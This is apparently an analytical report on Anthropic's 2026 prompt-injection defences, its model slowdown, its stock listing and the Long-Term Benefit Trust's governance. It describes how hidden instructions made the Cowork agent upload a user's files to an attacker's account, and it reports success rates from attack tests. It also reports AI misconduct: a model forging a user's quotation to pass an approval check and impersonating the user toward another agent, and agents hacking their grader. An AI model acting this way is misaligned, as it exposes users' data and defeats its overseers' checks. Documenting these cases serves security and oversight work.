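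Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who may use each failure to improve the next attempt, although repeated attempts are easier to detect. A trick that works on one person's Claude will probably work on other people's too, because they use the same model. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarizes it. An average success rate reveals little about how many people one good attack could harm.

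### Cowork and a flaw Anthropic knew about

In January 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of Cowork, an agent for office work that can organize files on a user's computer and use a browser. By February 10 it was open to all paid plans on Macs. Anthropic's help page told users to keep sensitive files such as financial documents away from Cowork, to limit it to sites they trusted, and to "monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's leading model when Cowork came out, so its later rate of 16.7% is probably the closest measure of how well Cowork resisted attacks at launch.

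Two days after the launch, the security company PromptArmor showed that hidden instructions could make Cowork send a user's files to an attacker. Anthropic had limited Cowork's outgoing traffic to a list of approved addresses to prevent this kind of theft. But the list included Anthropic's own service, so Claude could upload the files to the attacker's account there (Willison, 2026).

The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* traced the flaw to the environment in which Claude runs code. Rehberger had reported it in October 2025. Anthropic first closed his report as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue, and later accepted it as a valid security vulnerability. It still had not fixed the flaw when it launched Cowork. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) quotes PromptArmor's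 description of the flaw as "acknowledged but not remediated". PromptArmor said it went public because Anthropic had put the risk on users.

About three months after Rehberger's report, Anthropic chose to launch a product for less technical people without fixing this flaw, though it is not known to have decided never to fix it. Nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, so any agent carries some risk. But this flaw was a specific route for stealing files, and Anthropic could probably have closed it by allowing uploads only to the user's own account.

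Rehberger, PromptArmor and Zenity demonstrated attacks, but none of them showed that a criminal had stolen from a customer. Security companies also gain attention and business from alarming demonstrations. Even so, the attacks worked on products that Anthropic had already released.

### How well the newer defenses work

Newer Claude models resist prompt injection much better, but the measured improvement depends heavily on the attacks used in the test. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny called it "our least prompt injectable model yet", a remark Willison quoted. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

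Good scores on familiar attacks can go out of date within weeks. By September, Anthropic was testing with new browser attacks, and 2.09% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without extra safeguards. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance that an attacker would break Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after the reported results expanded to include nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

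The system card for Fable 5.1, published on September 1, gives separate results for several kinds of work. The safeguards in the last two columns are detectors that scan what Claude reads for hidden instructions. For browsing, they also include a second check on what Claude is about to do.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Success without these safeguards | Success with them | Scenarios broken despite them |
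|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Successes were very uneven across scenarios. With the safeguards on, the older coding attacker broke only 18 of the 40 scenarios, whereas 200 independent attempts per scenario, each with a 2.05% chance of success, would have broken about 39.

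Gray Swan trained the stronger coding attacker for longer, on more varied attacks, and on the same scenarios used in the test. Anthropic considers these conditions far more favorable to the attacker than real ones, because real attackers rarely know the target so well or get 200 attempts without someone noticing. That caution is fair, but a determined attacker who can practice on a similar setup might still find a way into most coding tasks. Anthropic plans to make this harsher test its main one for coding.

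One of Anthropic's other safety measures made the coding results worse. To prevent misuse, a filter can pass requests to Fable 5.1 that look like hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Before Anthropic added the detectors, all the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter therefore left honest users with a model that was easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters affect one another.

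Fable 5.1 did very well on a benchmark that Gray Swan created with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government center and several AI developers. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, compared with 9.2% against the best rival, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% against most others. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special defenses against prompt injection, while the rivals may have had such defenses.

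This is better evidence than a company's own test, because Gray Swan chose and ran the attacks. But Anthropic left out models that Gray Swan's recent competitions had targeted. It said including them would be unfair, since attacks tailored to one model tend to work best on that model.

Results for the models Anthropic has released since then were not uniformly better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 22, says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the weakness concerns text users paste in themselves, such as a document containing hidden instructions they haven't noticed.

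In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported this improvement for Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. Anthropic released the successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the table above describes Anthropic's defenses as of September.

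### From human approval to automatic checks

During the Chrome pilot, Anthropic called permissions its first line of defense. Users decided which sites Claude could visit, and by default Claude asked them before it made a purchase, published anything or shared personal data. In the general release, Claude approves actions by itself if it judges them safe, although users can switch back to manual approval. A classifier blocks any action that doesn't match the user's original request. Claude Code now uses the same system by default, under the name auto mode.

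With these checks and the detectors running, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser test, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5. The company reviewed the successful attacks by hand and rated them all low-severity. Automatic checks may well be safer than asking people, who can fall into clicking "approve" without reading. But if the classifier misses a new kind of attack, a person may not get the chance to stop it.

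The classifier sometimes also has to stop Claude from getting around restrictions when no attacker is involved. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use and found this in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, Fable 5.1 invented a quotation from the user to satisfy a safety check that required the user's approval before a deletion. In another, it pretended to be the user when giving orders to a second agent, and auto mode blocked the command. Like prompt injection, these cases show how hard it is for an automated system to verify that an instruction came from the user.

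### Whether warnings are enough

PromptArmor complained that Anthropic told people to keep sensitive files away from Cowork while encouraging them to use it to organize their desktops. Willison thought it was unfair to ask people who aren't programmers to watch for signs of prompt injection.

Criticism of the advice to monitor Claude is justified, because an attacker can hide instructions in white text on a white background, and a file can be gone before the user notices anything odd. In 2024 Anthropic was advising developers, who could reasonably run computer use on an isolated machine with no private data. But an office worker who buys Cowork to deal with personal files and email can't keep it away from that data without losing most of what they paid for.

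The warnings still let cautious customers make an informed choice, and they are evidence against any suggestion that Anthropic hid the danger. Anthropic has also been more open than its largest rivals: VentureBeat found in an early 2026 comparison that it had published attack success rates for different kinds of agent work, while OpenAI and Google had not. Anthropic said it published such results to help customers decide what to deploy and to encourage other companies to invest in defenses. Publishing an 11.2% failure rate for a browser extension could put customers off, so it is some evidence that these reasons were sincere.

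Anthropic's argument that release improves defenses also has some support. When an attack succeeds against a model, the company adds it to a library that it uses to train later models and detectors. On the same set of browser attacks, the success rate fell from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5, before any extra safeguards. However, the library draws on automated attackers and hired testers as well as real use, and Anthropic has not said how much each contributed. It could have learned a lot from a small group of volunteers, as it set out to do with Chrome, so the need to learn does not explain why it opened Cowork to every paid plan on Macs within about a month.

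Competition is a more likely explanation. When Anthropic announced the Chrome pilot, it called browser agents "inevitable" and noted that other companies were already producing them. Demand for Cowork and Claude Code also left Anthropic short of compute, so delaying them would have cost it revenue.

Anthropic broke no known promise by releasing these products, since it never said they were immune to attack. It has also been willing to delay wide release, limiting the Chrome pilot and holding back its Mythos-class models over their hacking ability. The Cowork launch is harder to reconcile with its promise to be good to its users, because Anthropic had already acknowledged the flaw and could have fixed it before giving the product to people who were unlikely to spot an attack.

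## Calling for a slowdown while going public

In 2026 Anthropic prepared to go public while urging the AI industry to slow down. According to The Next Web, the company confidentially filed for its stock listing on June 1. In a paper published on June 5, it called for a coordinated slowdown among the leading developers, warning that recursive self-improvement could outpace society's ability to manage the risks. It did not offer to pause alone. Four days later it released Claude Fable 5, which briefly made it the clear leader in publicly available AI.

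### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay

Anthropic did slow some of its own work that summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on September 1 that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. The unauthorized actions happened in tests that Anthropic deliberately ran without Claude's normal safeguards against hacking. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they welcomed such changes, but some wanted more.

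Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September after three years at Anthropic, wanted much more. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), he warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. This is serious insider testimony, but he was judging the company's overall course, and many colleagues who knew the same things stayed.

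The same month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

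Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show the behavior researchers needed to study. Now that models could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, he believed an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic committed to doing only one part of Amodei's plan on its own, giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Limits on the pace of progress would require other companies in democratic countries to join, with government support where the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate. Slowing AI worldwide would require governments to negotiate with authoritarian states. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

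### What the prospectus told investors

Anthropic's prospectus, published the next month, apparently matched the essay on who should slow down. Mowshowitz read it as saying that Anthropic would bring in the evaluators on its own, but that the rest of the plan had to cover the whole industry. Anthropic therefore does not seem to have promised the public a unilateral slowdown while telling investors there would be none.

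The two documents differ more in their priorities. Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit", while the company stressed in its prospectus the need to "expand revenue rapidly". A company can try to do both, but an investor who read only the prospectus would have had little idea how urgent Amodei thought the danger was.

The sharpest conflict is over recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote in September that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all", but Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that it was the core of Anthropic's business plan. Amodei later offered a way to reconcile the two by describing self-improvement as a spectrum, with AI that writes code for filtering data at one end and AI that builds its own successors without human involvement or understanding at the other. He wrote of the latter that "it would be dangerous and ill-advised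 for any AI company to do it".

That distinction is reasonable, since Anthropic could profit from AI that speeds up its researchers without letting AI replace them. But somebody still has to draw the line between the two. Amodei suggested drawing it with a law that would make companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Until lawmakers set such a limit, investors can expect Anthropic to automate much of its research while the public expects it to stop early.

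### The listing and the protest

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, called the $81 billion offering the largest on record. That sum apparently leaves out extra shares that brought the final total to about $94 billion.

On the same day, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Coxon spoke at the protest, which took place shortly after the MisAnthropic Statement came out. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei published his second essay and announced that the company had begun to slow down.

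### What Anthropic delayed

In the change that drew the most attention, Anthropic postponed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

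Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which reprints part of a TechCrunch article, reports that smaller-scale research and development continued and would let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Meanwhile, the company was setting up highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, cleaning its training data and replacing outside software with its own. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

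Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors a much longer slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the group's model predicts the delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

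Amodei and Lifland can both be right because they are measuring different things. Amodei is describing when one product will be ready, which matters in a close commercial race. Lifland is estimating when AI will become dangerous, which depends on experiments Anthropic is still running as well as this training run. His number comes from a model too speculative to rely on heavily, but his measure is the one that matters for safety.

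Amodei also revealed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which he said were not good enough for more capable models. In August, the company had disclosed a long-unnoticed gap in these filters. The release pause has no fixed end and is separate from the pretraining delay, which concerns a model Anthropic has not yet built. Some news reports conflated the two. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), for example, described a six-week delay to a model's release.

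*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) noted that all current models remained on sale, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released only three weeks earlier. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This restriction may matter more for self-improvement than the release pause, since a model can speed up research inside the company without going on sale.

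### The 14-day wait and the staff transfers

Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might grow. The rule restricts only that use, so staff can study the new model during the two weeks and keep using older models for capabilities research.

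Lifland expects this modest rule to achieve more than the six-week delay because it would apply again with each new model. He predicts that if Anthropic kept following the rule as AI took over more of the research, it would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. But companies often improve a model in small steps, so Anthropic could weaken the rule considerably by counting only major versions as new models.

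The staff transfers may last longer. In recent months, Anthropic had indefinitely moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train its models and run them efficiently. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. This was a bigger sacrifice than the summer's transfers, which involved product engineers who could go back once they met the criteria.

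A hundred people are about 2% of Anthropic's workforce, but they are presumably a much larger share of the teams that build frontier models. How much their departure slows those teams depends on whether Anthropic hires replacements or gives their work to Claude.

### What METR can check

Outsiders can see which models Anthropic sells, but not which ones it is holding back, when it starts a training run, or what its staff use a new model for. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on such a deception. That is plausible, given how many employees would know, but much less reliable than an outside check.

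METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports, is in the best position to provide one. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Johnson also lists SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture as embedded evaluators, but Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR and more limited rights to publish.

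In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. The acceleration Amodei warned about was therefore real, and his own company was one of the places where it was happening. But Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking much of METR's reasoning.

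The evaluators can report that Anthropic has broken a commitment, but they cannot stop it from breaking one. To test the November measures, METR could publish when the next pretraining run started, how much computing power went to capabilities research during the delay, and whether anyone used a new model for that research in the model's first 14 days.

### What Anthropic left to governments

Amodei's second essay also outlined a federal law that would go well beyond what Anthropic was doing voluntarily.

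| Measure | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants from others |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Has had them since October | A legal requirement for all frontier companies |
| Waiting period before a new model helps with capabilities research | 14 days, as an experiment | 60 to 90 days at first, set by law |
| Holding back models whose safeguards are not ready | Delays and pauses at its own discretion | A government power to block training, internal use or release |
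| Risk assessments | Publishes Risk Reports under its own policy | A legal duty to assess risk whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally |
| Slowing AI worldwide | No commitment | Coordination between governments, including with China |

In September, the evaluators were the only measure Anthropic offered to adopt on its own, and according to Mowshowitz it told investors the same in October. By the end of November, it had delayed a training run and adopted a short waiting period without waiting for its rivals. This gap between words and conduct favors the company, which did more than it had said it would.

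The third row reflects worse on Anthropic. Amodei wants the government to be able to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic imposed a similar rule on itself until it dropped its pause promise in February. Dropping the promise is consistent with supporting a law, since a law would bind competitors too. But for now, no rule requires Anthropic to do what Amodei thinks every company should have to do.

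The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, described the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of the pressure that investors and competition put on Anthropic. Competition is a plausible explanation. Constantin reported that, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in the performance of its Gemini models.

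Amodei also wrote that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This was a marked change from the draft bill leaked in October, which would have overridden much state law.

### Why the shares rose

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. The week before, they had fallen below their $83 IPO price. If investors had expected Anthropic to lose many customers because of the delay, the price would probably have fallen.

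One day's trading is weak evidence, though. Nolan reported weekend rumors that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The rumors could have excited investors, although the company had not confirmed them and some experts were skeptical. Other investors may have thought that better security made an expensive disaster less likely, or that six weeks hardly mattered.

The rise also doesn't prove that the delay was an empty gesture. How credible the delay was as a signal depends on what Anthropic expected to lose when it decided, and it could not have known how the market would react, particularly with its shares already wavering. It also gave up time in a close race. But the delay looks like a much smaller sacrifice than the company's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, which put billions of dollars of revenue at risk.

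If shareholders tolerate a six-week delay, as the market's reaction suggests, Anthropic can't easily blame them for its decision not to delay somewhat longer. A delay of a year or more would be different, because Anthropic would have to keep paying for compute under its contracts whether or not it had better models to sell.

The phrase "recently decided" leaves the date of the decision unclear, but Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November, so it may have decided on the delay before the listing. If it did, people who bought shares on November 19 didn't know about a decision that Amodei considered very substantial. They have little to complain about, because they made money when he announced it, but the company would have kept quiet about the decision until the sale was over.

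### Whether Anthropic should stop

The technology critic Dave Karpf thinks Amodei would have put off the listing if his fears had outweighed his ambitions. Anthropic could have afforded to wait because it already had large cash reserves.

But postponing the sale would not by itself have slowed any research, for the same reason. The proceeds could even help Anthropic survive a pause. Karpf's argument is therefore better as a test of Amodei's priorities than as a proposal for making AI safer. He has a point about priorities, because Anthropic took on public shareholders, who will expect growth, while Amodei was saying that growth in AI's abilities had to slow.

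Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a more basic objection. His institute wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, and he signed the MisAnthropic Statement. For someone with that view, a six-week delay and a two-week wait would not address the main problem, since Anthropic would still be building what he thinks nobody can yet build safely.

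Amodei answered this kind of criticism by writing that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post argued against Anthropic stopping alone. If the chance of a good outcome were about 80% with Anthropic developing AI quickly and 60% with a less careful company doing so, the commenter reasoned, Anthropic would make things worse by dropping out.

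That reasoning supports staying in the field but doesn't show how fast Anthropic should go. It also treats the company's effect on its rivals as fixed, whereas Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic is drawing others into two races, one toward superintelligence and one toward better safety practices. He considers its best practices still badly inadequate, so he doubts the second race makes up for the first.

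Lifland proposes something between Amodei's pacing and a permanent stop. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. This plan would answer Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, though it relies on a government that has shown little interest in a pause.

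Amodei seems to need such an agreement too, by his own figures. He thinks AI safety requires an extra year or two, but he estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Tighter chip controls might lengthen that lead. If they don't, the United States would fall behind by taking that long, unless it persuaded China to slow down too. Lifland, who thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, says Amodei gave international coordination too little attention in the second essay.

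## Who controls Anthropic after the stock listing

Anthropic's leaders can end its delays and pauses whenever they choose, so it matters who could overrule them. The company treats its governance as part of its safety brand. In its prospectus, Anthropic called the structure "novel" and said it had created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to help the company balance its goals responsibly. Investors who bought shares in November have very little say. Seven co-founders and the trustees hold most of the power, and employees could decide a serious dispute between the two groups.

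### Who elects the directors

Only one of Anthropic's five classes of stock carries both a regular vote and a share of the profits:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, at one vote per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company that the co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote, through a single share | No |
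| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

The board has seven seats. According to Zinner, the LTBT has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026, and the general vote fills the other three. The founders' 50.1% therefore lets them choose all three. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes.

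The founders who control the Class F share are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity but would keep control even after doing so.

Public shareholders could gain influence if the founders disagreed. Lichtenberg reports that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A shares. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, which could take decades. In *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, Dina (2026) adds that each founder can name a ranked list of successors and keep it confidential, so outsiders may not know who would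 inherit this power.

Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the listing, before a small dilution from extra shares, but neither has a general vote. Their influence is more likely to come from their supply and financing contracts, though Zinner points out that contractual rights do not show that a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

### Who chooses the trustees

The LTBT has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the prospectus. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit.

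The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, unlike the founders, who each held ordinary shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price. But Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. None of the four trustees is known mainly for AI safety work, which supports his view. The trustees and the directors they choose could still stop a reckless release, but they would need Anthropic's researchers or outside evaluators to tell them it was reckless.

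### If the trust's directors tried to stop a release

Suppose Anthropic has a new model that would earn billions of dollars, but the four directors chosen by the LTBT think its safeguards are too weak, while the three chosen by the founders want to release it. The LTBT's directors would win the vote 4–3. Under Delaware law, a company's board has authority over its business and can dismiss the chief executive, so Dario Amodei would have to comply or risk losing his job. The founders couldn't use their 50.1% to remove the four directors, because the general vote doesn't cover those seats.

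The outcome is less certain if the LTBT's side is missing a director. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the forum writer loops (2026), describes the board in early October, when the LTBT had appointed Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan but its fourth seat was empty. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Amodei would have decided a 3–3 vote on the release.

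The LTBT's control of the fourth seat may be weaker in another way. Zinner reports that filling one of the LTBT's seats requires an additional approval. Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that the LTBT can remove at most three directors. If the founders or their allies can block a change in the fourth seat, the LTBT can be sure of only three of seven votes, one short of a majority.

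Even four united directors might not have the final say. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the LTBT. This is presumably one of the limited matters on which employees can vote their Class E stock. In his summary of the filing, he does not give the majority they would need or say whether they could reverse a single decision or would have to change the trust itself. If a bare majority of employees is enough, the founders might be able to overrule the LTBT within days, whereas a very high threshold would protect it unless employees were nearly unanimous. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes an older charter, which Anthropic has since replaced, that set one threshold at 85% of the ordinary voting power.

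Employees would have reasons to take either side. Many own shares and would lose money if Anthropic held back a profitable model, but many joined because they were worried about AI.

Employees and investors could overrule Anthropic's board without a formal vote. OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, and did so. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recalls that employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Anthropic's employees might accept a delayed product more easily than OpenAI's accepted losing their chief executive, but no board can run an AI company if most of its researchers leave.

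The LTBT is not known to have blocked a release, and Amodei presented the November pause as the company's own decision, so the trust's power in a conflict remains untested.

### The complaint that the trust is weak and opaque

Well before the listing, critics asked whether stockholders could override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In October, loops found no override in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, called the trust opaque but credited it with the power to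 stop company decisions.

Anthropic has defended the structure as a way to protect its safety mission from short-term commercial pressure. This defense is strong with respect to outside shareholders, who can sell their shares if they dislike a six-week delay but can't vote Amodei out or force a sale of the company. Anthropic also kept its promise to let the LTBT elect a majority of the board.

The defense is weaker when the commercial pressure comes from the founders. They run the company, own a large amount of its stock and, with the support of enough employees, can apparently overrule the trust that is supposed to check them. Anthropic may have had a good reason for an override, since trustees can make mistakes and nobody outside the trust elects them. But a company that cites its governance as a reason to trust it should let people see how the override works. Publishing the full trust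 agreement would settle much of this dispute.

### What a public benefit corporation owes

Anthropic's directors must balance profit against the public interest, but Delaware law does not say how much weight to give each. Directors generally meet this duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve.

In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary one. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk unfit to run a public forum, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered the public's interests.

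The law therefore mainly protects directors who choose to give up profit. If the LTBT's directors halted a lucrative model, a stockholder would have trouble winning a lawsuit over the lost revenue. The law would also protect directors who considered the risks and released the model anyway.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. At a listed company, they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, so a pension fund could easily qualify. Someone Claude had harmed might have other legal claims but could not bring this one. Such suits have been very rare, and no stockholder is known to have won one by showing that a listed company neglected its public purpose. Few public benefit corporations are listed, and all but Anthropic are fairly small.

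Anthropic stayed in Delaware. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026) reported that some shareholders wanted this because the state's laws protect their access to the courts. SpaceX had moved to Texas before its listing.

### Which promises bind the company

Anthropic's promises differ in who can change them and who can go to court over them:

| Kind of promise | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
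|---|---|---|
| Company policy, such as the Responsible Scaling Policy | The board, after consulting the LTBT | Nobody directly |
| Contract, such as a compute commitment | Both parties together | The other party |
| Corporate charter | The board and stockholders, sometimes with the LTBT's consent | Stockholders |
| Statute, such as California's SB 53 | Lawmakers | Usually a government, and sometimes private parties |
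| Statement to investors | The company, by issuing a correction | Regulators, and investors who lost money |

Anthropic has made many of its commercial promises in contracts and most of its safety promises in policies. Google can sue if Anthropic doesn't pay for computing power, but nobody could sue to enforce the old promise to pause. The company could make a safety promise much harder to drop by writing it into the charter and requiring the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent to any change. It could also sign a contract with an outside evaluator that sets a penalty for breaking the promise.

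Securities law is stricter than a company policy but has a different purpose. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets people who bought shares in an offering recover losses if the company's registration statement contained important errors or omissions. They usually don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them, but they must trace their shares to that statement. Officials who wrote to SpaceX in June feared that letting insiders sell early would make tracing harder, according to the Comptroller of Maryland's *Comptroller joins coalition urging SpaceX to strengthen governance ahead of IPO* (2026). People who bought Anthropic shares at $83 and still held them at the end of November had no loss to recover, because the price was higher.

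The law also punishes false statements rather than dangerous conduct. If Anthropic honestly tells investors that it will keep building risky systems, it has met its duty to them. Courts are reluctant to treat vague ideals as promises. Google was not bound by its motto "Don't Be Evil", even though it featured the motto in its 2004 prospectus.

### What five states asked for

Shortly before the listing, officials from Maryland, Illinois, Colorado, Connecticut and New Mexico wrote to Amodei and the board. Eastmoney reports that they wanted Anthropic to do three things before its shares began trading:

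- Explain how it would manage the existential risks it had warned about, including loss of human control over AI.
- Give shareholders real power to hold its leaders to account, set an end date for the founders' special rights, and disclose more about how the LTBT works.
- Commit to public reports on how delayed model releases would affect its revenue, cash flow, profits and ability to pay its debts.

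Maryland's comptroller, Brooke Lierman, said the retirement savings of teachers, firefighters and police officers were at risk. New Mexico's treasurer, Laura Montoya, called the requests a minimum that every AI company should meet. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, had gone further and urged Anthropic to pause the listing, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*, but the listing went ahead on schedule.

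The second demand could work against the first, because shareholders with more power might punish a costly delay. The founders' control protects Anthropic from that. An end date for that control would be safer if the LTBT could resist shareholders by itself, which is another reason to publish the LTBT's rules.

The third demand has no such drawback. Anthropic has since delayed its next model, but it is not known to have published the kind of report the officials wanted. Such a report would let investors judge how much caution the company can afford, and would make it harder for its leaders to exaggerate the cost.

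### The public benefit fund

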